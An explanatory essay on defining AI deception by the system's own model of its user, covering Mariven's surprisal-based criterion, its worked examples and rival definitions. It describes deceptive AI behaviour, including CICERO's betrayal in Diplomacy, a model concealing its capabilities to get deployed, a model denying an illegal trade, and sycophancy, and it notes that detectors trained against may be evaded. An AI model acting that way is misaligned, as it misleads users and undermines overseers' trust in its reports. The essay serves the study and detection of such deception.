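# Defining AI deception by the system's own model of its user

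## What does it mean to define deception by the system's own model of its user?

Deception ordinarily means causing someone to believe something false. An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot can do this to its user, and researchers who want to detect or prevent it need to define which outputs count as deceptive. Any such definition has to refer in some way to what the user ends up believing. One proposal takes that information from the AI system itself. It defines an output as deceptive if the system predicts that the output will move the user's beliefs away from what the system believes.

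In *a criteron for deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice deceives Bob when she tells him something that, according to her model of Bob, will move his view of the situation further from hers. The test uses only Alice's models of the world and of Bob, either of which may be wrong. The post applies the same test to any system that models the world, models how others see it, and chooses what to tell them on that basis. An earlier philosophy paper, *Lying, risk and accuracy* (*Analysis*, 2017), takes a closely related approach. It explains why lying is blameworthy by the inaccuracy the liar expects to cause in a trusting listener's beliefs.

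### Falsehood and deception

Lying and deceiving are different acts. On the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains, a person lies by stating what she believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. It is still a lie if the listener doesn't believe it. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a person has deceived someone only if a false belief results.

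A true sentence can mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter. A false sentence, meanwhile, need not mislead anyone. If a servant falsely tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home," a visitor who knows the custom learns only that this is a bad time to call. In both cases, judging whether the speaker misled the listener by checking whether the sentence is true gives the wrong answer.

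Palters can mislead real people, and AI systems can produce them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model, which argued for or against the theory. In one experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among people who heard the case for the conspiracy, belief still rose by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The same model had raised belief by 11.9 points without the instruction. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the model's claims for the conspiracies false, but belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate content, which suggests that selection and emphasis caused much of the increase.

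### Where the user's beliefs come from

The wording of an output does not determine whether it is deceptive, so a definition of deception needs a source for the user's beliefs, called its reference. The reference could be the actual user, a listener model (a model of the user's beliefs that researchers build outside the system they are judging), or the system's own user model (whatever inside the system represents its user, including what the user believes).

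*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by its effect on the actual user, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This functional definition relies on patterns of behavior and their effects, and leaves open whether the system literally has beliefs or goals. The paper's best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England against any such invasion. An observer can call this deceptive without knowing whether CICERO has beliefs or goals.

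Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, take the same approach and borrow from biologists' work on animal signals. They call a signal deceptive when it leads the receiver to form a belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the sender. They also require the receiver's belief to conflict with the sender's, though the receiver's belief may happen to be true. An evaluator who applies this condition has to find out what the system believes, even though the definition was meant to avoid mental states.

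Finding out what the user believes is hard. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o about an everyday question such as whether to start investing, and then rated the statement again. In some conditions the model had hidden instructions to steer the conversation. The researchers also tested whether existing tools that score text for manipulation, deception or persuasiveness could replace the ratings. Of nine such scores, eight had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth had a correlation of only 0.137. Learning what the actual user believes therefore probably requires asking, which is possible in a study but impractical in millions of private conversations. Even the user's answer may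 not settle whether the model deceived them. One of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and a higher rating on that does not show that the model misled anyone.

Defining deception by what the actual user comes to believe also makes the verdict depend on luck, since a system that tells a plain lie to a skeptic has deceived nobody. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) deals with this by counting attempts. It defines a system as strategically deceptive if it systematically tries to give someone else a false belief as a means to some end, whether or not it succeeds. However, a survey of users will not reveal an attempt, because an attempt is a fact about the system.

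*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a listener model instead of a survey to estimate what the listener believes. Language models talk to each other in pairs. In one task, a seller who knows the truth about a house's five features tries to persuade a buyer to come to a showing. The listener model, a separate language model, reads the dialogue and estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature. The paper defines belief misalignment as the buyer's distance from the truth at the end of the conversation minus the distance at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said. On 60 dialogues across four tasks, this measure correlated at 0.788 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

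That is good evidence that people judge deception more by its effect on the listener than by the number of falsehoods. It is weaker evidence about the listener model itself, because the human raters were onlookers, and their ratings cannot show whether a real buyer would have believed what the simulated one did. The method is also demanding to apply, because someone must know the facts, break them into a list of features, and decide how trusting the listener is. The formal version assumes a naive listener who takes nearly every stated feature at face value, and many house buyers are warier than that. The seller in the experiment knows the facts, so distance from the truth and distance from the seller's own belief are the same. Outside the laboratory, a speaker may be mistaken, and a score based on the truth will then count an honest mistake as deception.

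An evaluator who takes the user's beliefs from the system's own user model needs access to the system's internals and a way to interpret them, rather than a survey or a list of facts. The system must also contain the relevant models. The definition does not apply to a program that shows everyone the same advertisement, however misleading, because that program has no user model.

### The case for the system's own user model

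Part of the appeal is that the evaluator doesn't need an outside theory of human belief. What people conclude from a sentence depends on what they already know, the tone, and what they think the speaker wants. Anyone who builds a listener model has to make assumptions about all of this. A language model has already learned much of it from human text, and the proposal uses that knowledge. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, though, because evaluators can misinterpret the system's user model, and checking their interpretation requires some independent idea of what users believe.

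The proposal also separates deception from honest error. Suppose Steffi mistakenly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether she has deceived him. Under the proposal she has not, because her model of Paul predicts that his beliefs will move closer to hers. Likewise, a chatbot that cites a nonexistent article does not deceive the user if it treats the article as real, but the same citation is deceptive if the chatbot represents the article as invented and expects the user to trust the citation. The proposal does not require an intention to mislead. *A criterion for deception* points out that a system might select whatever statements get people to do what it wants, with their false beliefs as a by-product.

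The reference is also expected to improve as systems learn about people. A system that misleads people skillfully has to predict them well, so its user model should be most accurate where the danger is greatest. The evidence for this is modest so far. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcripts of their conversations, along with each participant's starting rating, and asked them to predict the rating afterward. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, far better than the text-scoring tools, but the typical error was still 20 points or more on the 100-point scale. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better. The models also gave their predictions in words, which may not match what they represent internally. It is reasonable to expect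 better user models from stronger systems, but this has not yet been shown, and a system with a poor user model could still mislead many people without predicting it.

### What an evaluator has to read

The definition compares the system's own belief, which is what it treats as true or probable, with the predicted user belief, which is what it expects the user to believe with or without a given output. An output is deceptive if it increases the distance between the two. Suppose a sales assistant puts the chance that a used car needs a new gearbox at 90%. It expects the customer to start at 40% and drop to 10% on reading that the car "passed its last inspection." The sentence may be true, but the definition counts it as deceptive because it moves the customer further from the assistant's own estimate. If that estimate had been 5%, the same sentence would have been honest.

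*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioral substitute for belief from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. A system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. This does not require anything like human conviction. Researchers can test for belief by changing the input and watching the behavior. If the behavior stays the same, the test cannot identify the belief.

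Even so, it can be hard to tell what the system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was a different model called Qwen. It was then very hard to get Gemini to drop the role. Gemini's claim to be Qwen looks like a lie, but the instruction may have changed what Gemini believes, or Gemini may just have been following the instruction. An evaluator who measures a belief in one conversation and assumes that it holds in the next may therefore find deception where there is none.

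Evidence can come from inside the system as well as from its behavior. A language model is a neural network, which processes text through a long series of calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. They change with every input, and they must contain whatever the network represents about the car or the customer while it composes a reply. Nobody can read them directly, because they are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

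A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. They might run thousands of true and false sentences through the network, record the activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about truth. Park and colleagues mention early "AI lie detectors" of this general kind, which try to predict whether a model represents a sentence as true or false, regardless of its output. For the predicted user belief, researchers would need a different probe, one for what the user thinks.

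A readout is any method that turns activations into a statement of what the system represents. A probe is one example, and a second model that translates activations into sentences would be another. Asking the system what it expects the user to believe is less safe, because the answer is another output and could itself be deceptive. Readouts can also return the wrong quantity. In work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a system to report what it believes, a "human simulator" is a component that instead reports what a human observer would believe.

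Whether the proposal works depends on three questions. Does it correctly classify true but misleading statements, polite untruths, and less familiar cases? Can researchers read both the system's own belief and its prediction of the user's belief from a real system, and know that they have read them correctly? Would both remain reliable in a deceptive system? If training penalizes a system whenever a readout shows that it expects to mislead, the system may keep misleading people while its user model stops predicting that they will be misled.

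## How is the definition written as a formula, and how is it applied?

The fullest statement of the definition is the LessWrong post *A Criteron for Deception*, which Mariven published on 20 January 2026, according to LessWrong's *Deception* page. The post gives two versions. In the first, a speaker deceives a listener if she expects her statement to widen the gap between his beliefs and hers. In the second, she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. The versions usually agree, but they can differ when the listener knows something the speaker doesn't, and then the version based on surprise gives the better answer.

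### From divergence to surprise

Both versions use probabilities. Let ω be a possible state of the world, such as "the pump is faulty," and let p(ω) be the speaker's probability for it. Let q(ω) and q′(ω) be the listener's probabilities before and after the statement. The speaker doesn't know q or q′ exactly, so she relies on a model of the listener that gives a probability to each set of beliefs he might hold and predicts how he would revise them. For an AI system, p is the system's own belief, and its user model supplies q and q′, the predicted user belief without and with a given output.

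Surprisal measures how unexpected a fact is to someone who gave it a certain probability:

surprisal = −ln q(ω)

A fact's surprisal is 0 if the listener was certain of it, 0.69 if he gave it an even chance, and 2.30 if he gave it one chance in ten. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

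KL(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) ln [p(ω) / q(ω)]

The sum runs over all possible states. It is zero when the speaker and listener agree exactly and positive otherwise. Each state counts in proportion to the speaker's probability for it, so the listener's errors matter most for the states that she considers likely. On the divergence version, a statement is deceptive if

E[KL(p‖q′)] > E[KL(p‖q)]

where E is the average over all the beliefs that the speaker thinks the listener might hold.

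The surprise version follows in two steps. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the divergence splits into two sums:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) ln p(ω) − Σ p(ω) ln q(ω)

The first sum contains only the speaker's probabilities. Her own statement doesn't change those, so this sum is the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The rest is the listener's average surprisal, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each state is:

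E[Σ p(ω) (−ln q′(ω))] > E[Σ p(ω) (−ln q(ω))]

This inequality still averages separately over what the listener might believe and over how the world might be. Mariven's second step merges these into a single average over combinations of the two:

E[−ln q′(ω)] > E[−ln q(ω)]

This is the surprise version. It is equivalent to the divergence version only if, in the speaker's model, the listener's beliefs are independent of the true state, meaning that learning the true state would give her no further information about what he believes or will come to believe.

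In Mariven's example of a case where independence fails, a patient describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. She expects him to become confident of some specific diagnosis that she has no reason to favor. His beliefs will move away from hers, so the divergence version classes her honest description as deceptive. But she also expects his diagnosis to depend on what is really wrong with her.

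An example with two possible conditions shows that only the surprisal version gives the sensible verdict. The patient and doctor both start by giving each condition a 50% chance. The patient expects that, after hearing her symptoms, the doctor will put 90% on whichever condition she actually has. The expected divergence rises from 0 to 0.51 nats, because he will be at 90–10 while she is still at 50–50. His expected surprisal falls from 0.69 to 0.11 nats, because she expects him to have given the truth a probability of 90%.

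AI systems will often be in the patient's position. An assistant that lists a pump's error codes for an engineer may expect her to reach a diagnosis that it cannot reach itself. To apply the surprise version here, an evaluator needs two figures for the predicted user belief, one for what the system expects the engineer to believe if the pump is faulty and one for what it expects if the pump is sound.

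### A worked example

Suppose a repair assistant puts the probability that a pump is faulty at 0.9. It thinks the user puts it at 0.5 and predicts that the sentence "it passed its last inspection" will lower the user's estimate to 0.1. The user has no other information about the pump, so independence holds and the two versions agree.

Before the sentence, the user thinks the pump is equally likely to be faulty or sound, so either answer would carry a surprisal of 0.69 nats. Afterward, learning that the pump is faulty would carry a surprisal of 2.30 nats, and learning that it is sound would carry 0.11. The assistant considers the pump 90% likely to be faulty, so the expected surprisal is 0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 2.08 nats. That is higher than 0.69, so the sentence is deceptive.

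The assistant may be unsure what kind of user it is talking to. Suppose it gives equal odds to a trusting user, who would move to 0.1, and a skeptical one, who would move to 0.6.

| Predicted user | User's probability of a fault | Expected surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Trusting | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| Skeptical | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Equal chance of either | 0.1 or 0.6 | 1.32 |

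The sentence is still deceptive, even though it would bring the skeptical user slightly closer to the assistant's view. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the expected harm to the trusting user is about ten times the benefit to the skeptical one. The sentence counts as deceptive whenever the assistant assigns a probability above about 9% to the user being the trusting one.

This also means an evaluator can't average the predictions first. Suppose the skeptical user would move to 0.95 instead of 0.6. The average of 0.1 and 0.95 is 0.525, which is a little closer to the assistant's 0.9 than the user's starting point was. Putting 0.525 into the formula gives 0.65 nats, so the sentence appears honest. Calculating the surprisal for each user and then averaging gives 1.21 nats, so the sentence is clearly deceptive. A readout that recovers only the average predicted user belief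 would miss this case, so researchers also need to recover how uncertain the system is about its user.

Evaluators also have to choose which question the calculation covers. Mariven's formula covers the whole state of the world, while the pump calculation covers one fact. A long answer that informs the user about ten things and misleads them about one may well reduce their total expected surprisal, so an evaluator who wants to catch the misleading part has to run the calculation on that part alone.

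The comparison with the speaker's own belief distinguishes misleading someone from informing them. One score that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, called deceptive regret, adds up how much a listener's beliefs change over a conversation. It gives the same result whether the speaker corrects the listener or misleads them to the same degree, so the researchers went on to measure distance from the truth. Mariven's formula uses the speaker's probabilities to make the same distinction.

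### What the user thinks of the assistant

The figures of 0.1 and 0.6 depend on how each user interprets the sentence. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, a user who moves from 0.5 to 0.1 must think the assistant is nine times as likely to say "it passed its last inspection" about a sound pump as about a faulty one. The skeptical user thinks the assistant is one and a half times as likely to say this about a faulty pump as about a sound one, perhaps because an assistant with good news would have said that the pump was fine. Mariven gives the example of a résumé that claims a "top 400" place in a competition. An alert reader infers that the applicant came 301st or lower, since anyone who had done better would have written "top 300."

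To predict the user's reaction, the assistant therefore needs a model of the user's model of the assistant. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) formalize such nested beliefs in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. They start from the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph of a strategic situation. Its nodes are facts about the world, the agents' decisions and the agents' payoffs, and its arrows show what affects what and what each agent can observe. A standard MAID assumes that all the agents know the graph is correct, know that the others know it, and so on.

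The extended version drops that assumption. It uses a collection of "subjective MAIDs," each of which contains a description of the situation and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the subjective MAIDs in the collection. Since each of those contains its own distributions, the collection can represent what the AI system believes, what it believes the human believes, and so on to any depth. One subjective MAID in the collection is correct. A "coherence condition" requires agents to know their own beliefs, so an agent must give zero probability to any subjective MAID in which its beliefs differ from those it actually has.

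The paper's running example is an AI system that misunderstands a test. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports either high or low capabilities to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true level and is testing whether the system reports it honestly. The system wants to be deployed and wrongly believes that the human can see only the report and is screening for dangerous capabilities. Two subjective MAIDs are enough to describe this. The human is certain of the correct one, while the system is certain of the mistaken one and believes that the human is certain of it too.

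Many game-theoretic models could not represent this situation, because they require the agents to start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and differ only in what they have since learned. Here a common prior would have to give zero probability to the real situation, which the human is certain about. A definition of deception based on the speaker's model of the listener needs a formalism without this restriction, because that model may be wrong.

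Foxabbott and colleagues work out what the agents will do by cutting off the chain of beliefs at a fixed depth and reasoning upward from the bottom. In the test, they assume the system expects the human to believe its report. The system concludes that the human will deploy it exactly when it reports low capabilities, so it always reports low. The human anticipates this, looks at the true level, and deploys the system only if the report is honest. A highly capable system therefore conceals its abilities and is not deployed.

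Mariven's formula can be used to determine whether the report is deceptive, a question the paper doesn't address. A highly capable system knows that its capabilities are high. If it expects the report to lower the probability the human gives to this fact from the base rate of 10% to 1%, the human's expected surprisal rises from 2.30 to 4.61 nats. The report is then deceptive, even though the human can see the truth and believes none of the report. The framework takes each agent's beliefs as given, so researchers would still need another way to find them in a real network.

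### Whether a goal is also needed

The system's goal in that example is to be deployed, and the human's false belief is a means to it. Mariven's definition depends only on what the speaker expects, not on this motive. Most philosophers would object. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, used their work to list five conditions for deception. The deceiver must believe the claim to be false, have an addressee, intend to deceive, and provide some evidence that leads the addressee to the wrong conclusion, and the addressee must end up believing it. The philosopher J. Adler has argued that deception need not be intentional, but Heidenreich kept the intention condition because most other authors disagree with Adler.

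Logicians give intention its own symbol. In a 2010 definition by Sakama and colleagues, which Heidenreich judges the best of those he reviewed, agent i lies to agent j about p if

Cᵢⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ p

C stands for communicating, B for believing and I for intending, so this is the traditional definition of lying in symbols. Mariven's definition has no counterpart to the last term. It also replaces yes-or-no belief with probability, which lets it cover cases that the logic has to treat separately. For example, an estate agent who says the previous tenants were very satisfied, without knowing anything about them, neither believes nor disbelieves what he says. Philosophers call this bullshit, and it is not a lie under the formula above. But if the agent gives the claim a probability of 0.5 and expects his remark to move the customer from 0.5 to 0.9, the customer's expected surprisal rises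 from 0.69 to 1.20, so the remark is deceptive under Mariven's definition.

Mariven leaves intention out of the definition because it is hard to find in a machine and because, in Mariven's view, it is too unreliable even among humans to base a definition on. People often foresee a consequence without clearly intending it or clearly not intending it, and they decide only afterward whether to call it intended.

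Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for keeping it. He imagines a machine that tosses two coins to complete the statement "I will/will not trade on insider information. I will/will not admit this to the user." A quarter of the time, the machine outputs "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." This looks like deceit, but the machine did not select the concealment for its effect on anyone.

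Mariven's definition doesn't apply to this machine, because it has no model of the user. The problem returns if someone adds an accurate user model but leaves it disconnected from the coins. The machine then predicts that some of its statements will mislead, but the prediction doesn't affect what it says. Mariven avoids calling it deceptive by limiting the definition to systems that use their models of people to decide what to tell them. This restriction means that finding a prediction somewhere in a network is not sufficient evidence on its own. The definition still doesn't require a goal, since a system might consult its user model only to choose suitable vocabulary.

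Shkolnikov's stricter definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead the recipient and an objective that misleading them serves, though a prompt or a person may have supplied the objective. He proposes a test based on a stock-trading scenario, in which a model that has made an illegal trade keeps its gains by denying it, whereas a model that has made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model favors the false answer only when it benefits from it, that benefit is probably part of the reason. If it favors false answers in both situations, something else is the cause. In experiments on two families of openly available models, he found that behavior can look deceptive without coming from the mechanism it suggests. Other experiments showed that changing what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer, so at least some of this behavior depends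 on the recipient.

He also warns against judging a model by a single answer. A language model scores the possible next words and often picks among them at random, so it can give a false answer even though it scored the true one much higher. For the same reason, an evaluator using Mariven's formula should calculate expected surprisal for the answers the model favors as well as the one it produced.

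Thormann gives a more detailed account of the goal in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 work in progress. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, so Thormann defines simpler versions, called g-beliefs and g-desires, by what they do. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q are internal states whose joint function is to cause behavior that tends to bring about q if p is true. They have this function if they exist because a designer intended them to have this effect or because the effect was useful in training. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behavior.

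A thermostat qualifies in a very limited way, because it has one state for the current temperature and another for the target, and changing either can turn the heating on or off. A table does not qualify, because it cannot respond differently to different combinations of states. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight response does not qualify either, because the information and the reaction are not separate.

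With these terms, Thormann defines strategic deception. An entity E strategically deceives another agent A if and only if:

1. E's behavior causes A to g-believe p, which is false, or prevents A from coming to g-believe that p is false.
2. E g-believes that p is false.
3. E's g-beliefs and g-desires produce the behavior in the way that they function to. Specifically, E g-desires that A g-believe p (or that A not g-believe that p is false), and E g-believes that the behavior will make A g-believe p.

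If only conditions 2 and 3 hold, the deception is merely attempted. The target needs only g-beliefs, so it could be a person, an animal or another AI system. Condition 3 requires the deceiver to have g-beliefs that track what the target g-believes and how it forms new ones. A thermostat cannot deceive anyone strategically, because its states concern only temperature. Like Mariven's definition, Thormann's therefore requires a user model, but it also requires that the deceiver desire the false belief and succeed in causing it.

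One of Thormann's main arguments is that a definition must distinguish deception from error. In his example, a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It represents this as true, tells a user so, and links to a forum post as proof. Thormann argues that two existing definitions count this as deceptive. Christian Tarsney's depends on whether a statement tends to move people away from what they would believe with full information and time to think. Leonard Dung's depends on whether a system can cause false beliefs because they serve its goals. Neither requires the system to disbelieve what it says. Thormann's definition does not count the model's statement as deceptive, but neither does Mariven's, which also excludes honest errors, so this argument does not support the further requirement of a desire.

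The desire matters in other cases. Imagine two repair assistants that both assign the fault a probability of 0.9 and predict that the inspection sentence will lower the user's estimate to 0.1. The first chooses the sentence because a reassured user closes the repair request, and its training rewarded closed requests. The second follows a company rule that every reply must begin with the latest inspection result, and uses its user model only to decide how technical to be. Both deceive the user on Mariven's definition, but only the first does on Thormann's. The first assistant uses the false belief only as a means to close the request, but that is enough to count as deception for Thormann, who accepts that a game-playing system deceives strategically if it misleads its opponent whenever this improves its chances of winning.

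The definitions differ in the same way on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Thormann does not count a chatbot as deceptive if it agrees only because training penalized disagreement, unless it adapts its flattery to what each user is inclined to believe. Mariven's definition counts agreement as deceptive whenever the chatbot expects it to move the user further from the chatbot's own view and uses its model of the user to choose what to say.

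Thormann argues that his narrower category captures the more dangerous systems, because a system that deceives strategically can adapt its behavior to each person. This is plausible, but much of that ability comes from predicting what people will believe, which Mariven's definition also requires. Knowing about the desire helps predict what a system will do next. If the company bans the inspection sentence, the rule-following assistant will probably stop misleading people, while the other will look for a different way to reassure them. The difference hardly matters to the user who has just been told that the pump passed its inspection. Mariven's definition is therefore better for deciding which outputs to flag, and Thormann's is more useful for deciding which systems to worry about.

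Testing for the desire also takes more work than testing for the prediction. Thormann suggests training a probe to recognize when a model represents another agent as acquiring a false belief. Researchers would check whether that representation is active as the model finishes a deceptive answer, then alter it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. If it does, the prediction was helping to produce the deception. The alteration probably wouldn't change what the rule-following assistant says, since its answer doesn't depend on its prediction. Even a positive result would not show what the system gains from the false belief. To find that out, researchers would also need to vary the advantage, as Shkolnikov does, and see whether the model still prefers to mislead when it has nothing to gain.

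## Where does the definition disagree with other ways of judging deception?

Mariven's definition depends on what the system believes and what it expects the user to believe. An observer who judges by the facts or by the user's actual beliefs will therefore sometimes reach a different verdict. In several of these cases, the definition gives the better verdict. The harder cases arise because, before using the formula, an evaluator has to choose what to compare an output with and which questions to calculate it for.

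### When the system is mistaken or predicts nothing

In the pump example, the repair assistant expected the inspection sentence to lower the user's estimate of the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose the user is warier than expected and instead raises the estimate to 0.6. The assistant's own estimate is 0.9, so the sentence has brought the user closer to the assistant's view. A survey of the user would find no deception, but the sentence is still deceptive under the definition.

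A failed attempt to deceive still counts as deception under this definition, as it does for Apollo Research. Counting failed attempts is useful because the assistant may later say the same thing to a more trusting user. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) makes the same choice in an economic model of communication, judging a message by the sender's own model of how the receiver will interpret it.

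Conversely, a sentence can mislead the user without being deceptive under the definition. Suppose the assistant mentions that the pump last passed an inspection six years ago, expecting the user to notice the date and worry. The user overlooks the date, and the user's probability drops to 0.1. Because the assistant didn't foresee this, the sentence is not deceptive. That seems right for an isolated mistake, but it is less reassuring as a general policy, given the large errors that Shen and colleagues found in language models' predictions.

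The post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* similarly defines deception as knowingly giving a human false or misleading information. A commenter there calls "knowingly" a loophole, because a system could still do harm through negligence, self-deception or willful ignorance. The best reply is that honesty is only one requirement for a system, and that developers can separately measure how often it misleads people by accident. They would need to measure this, especially since training might produce misleading behavior that the system doesn't predict.

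If the system makes no prediction about the user, the definition gives no verdict, and an evaluator should record that rather than call the output honest. Biologists face many such cases. A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the male who responds. Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* discusses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of such signals, which requires no mental states. On this account, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from this. The benefit replaces intention because it explains why the misleading signal is no accident, since natural selection favors signals that benefit the sender. Training could favor a misleading sales phrase in the same way in a program with no user model, so Skyrms's account could cover that program even though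 Mariven's could not.

It is still hard to decide whether the firefly misleads anyone. Fallis and Lewis point out that once the males' responses have adapted to the mimicry, the signal only rules out the possibility that neither kind of female is nearby, and leaves the odds of a mate against a predator unchanged. Because the male's probabilities have become more accurate, they concluded that the signal is not deceptive, though they admitted that it seems to be. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they later proposed a new theory of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

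A system may also be wrong about the world. Suppose the pump is sound, but the assistant gives a fault a probability of 0.9. The inspection sentence then moves the user toward the truth, so a measure based on the facts would count it as informative, but the definition still counts it as deceptive. A reader of *a criteron for deception* made the equivalent point about lying, that someone who thinks 2 + 2 = 5 and tells you it is 4 is lying. The post had described a lie as a statement that contradicts reality, and Mariven agreed that this was a slip and that the speaker's view of the world is what counts.

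False beliefs are a bigger problem for the definition when they are convenient. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* raises the possibility that some chatbots are sincere when they flatter their users. If training that rewards agreement changes what a chatbot believes as well as what it says, then agreeing with a user moves the user toward the chatbot's own belief, and the definition counts that as honest. The definition alone would not reveal this problem, but an evaluator could look for it by checking whether the chatbot's belief about the same question changes from one user to the next.

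### Silence and omission

Suppose a customer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the pump is faulty and asks the price of a new filter. The assistant, which puts the chance at 90%, gives the price and doesn't mention the fault. The customer's expected surprisal is 2.08 nats both before and after the answer, so the answer is not deceptive under the definition. But the customer is badly informed compared with what would have happened if the assistant had mentioned the fault and expected the customer's estimate to rise to 80%, which would have lowered the expected surprisal to 0.36 nats.

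Mariven compares the user's beliefs after a statement with the user's beliefs before it. Sobel instead compares them with what another available message would have produced. In his definition, a message *m* is deceptive when the true state is θ if the sender could have sent some message *n* for which

μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1

Here μ(·|m) and μ(·|n) are the receiver's probabilities after each message. The message *n* must leave the receiver thinking θ is possible, while ρ is a set of probabilities that rules θ out. The beliefs *m* produces are therefore a mixture of those *n* would have produced and something completely wrong. Silence can be one of the messages, so staying silent is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that brought the receiver closer to the truth in this sense.

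This makes the assistant that withholds the fault deceptive, but it also covers many other cases. Sobel accepts that revealing part of the truth is deceptive whenever full disclosure is feasible. A chatbot can almost always say more, so most short answers would be deceptive. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping people in the dark counts as deceiving them. Fallis and Lewis side with those who say it doesn't, but they note that others, including Chisholm and Feehan, count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception.

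Some omissions still count as deceptive when the baseline is the user's earlier beliefs. Suppose a different customer starts with a 0.5 probability that the pump has a fault and asks directly whether it has any, and the assistant talks about the warranty. If the assistant expects the customer to infer that nothing is wrong and drop to 0.3, expected surprisal rises from 0.69 to 1.12 and the evasion is deceptive. The definition misses cases where the user already holds a false belief and the system leaves it alone.

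A sensible compromise is to use Sobel's comparison where the system has a duty to inform the user, such as when the user asks a direct question or the system's job is to report faults. In other cases, the user's earlier belief can remain the baseline. Someone would have to list those duties, and a system could exploit any omissions, but a general duty to say everything relevant would be unworkable.

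### Simplification and the triviality objection

The commenter who objected to "knowingly" also described two teachers who give a student the same basic but flawed model, one as a step toward deeper understanding and the other to manipulate the student. The student's beliefs may change in the same way in both cases, but only the second teacher seems to be deceiving anyone. The commenter concludes that the ordinary idea of deception depends on motive.

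Under Mariven's definition, both teachers get the same verdict if they predict the same changes. Suppose the lesson is that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A student who had pictured atoms as solid balls probably now has a better idea of atoms overall, but a worse idea of how electrons move. The teacher can reduce the error by adding that the picture is simplified. A teacher who expects the student to take the picture literally, and could prevent this with one sentence but doesn't, is misleading the student about how electrons move. An evaluator could reasonably flag the omission whatever the motive.

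Definitions based on benefit can also classify cooperative speakers as deceptive. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, treats a sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, each with their own measure of how much distortion matters. He finds cases in which they cooperate perfectly and neither exploits the other, yet Skyrms's theory counts the signal as deceptive.

The commenter objects more broadly that the problem arises with every output. Whatever an AI system says, a human will almost certainly move away from the truth about something. A highly capable system will predict some of these changes, so all of its outputs will count as knowingly misleading. If the definition instead required the human to be wrong about everything, nothing would count as deceptive. If this triviality objection is right, a system will look less honest as it gets better at prediction.

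The formula partly avoids this because it adds up gains and losses over all the possible states. Fallis and Lewis use a shell game to show why that matters. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a spectator turns over the third cup and finds it empty. The spectator's probability for each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state, so seeing the empty cup counts as misleading because one of the remaining cups is also empty. Mariven's formula counts showing the cup as honest, because a performer who knows that the ball is under the first cup expects the spectator's surprisal to fall from 1.10 to 0.69 nats.

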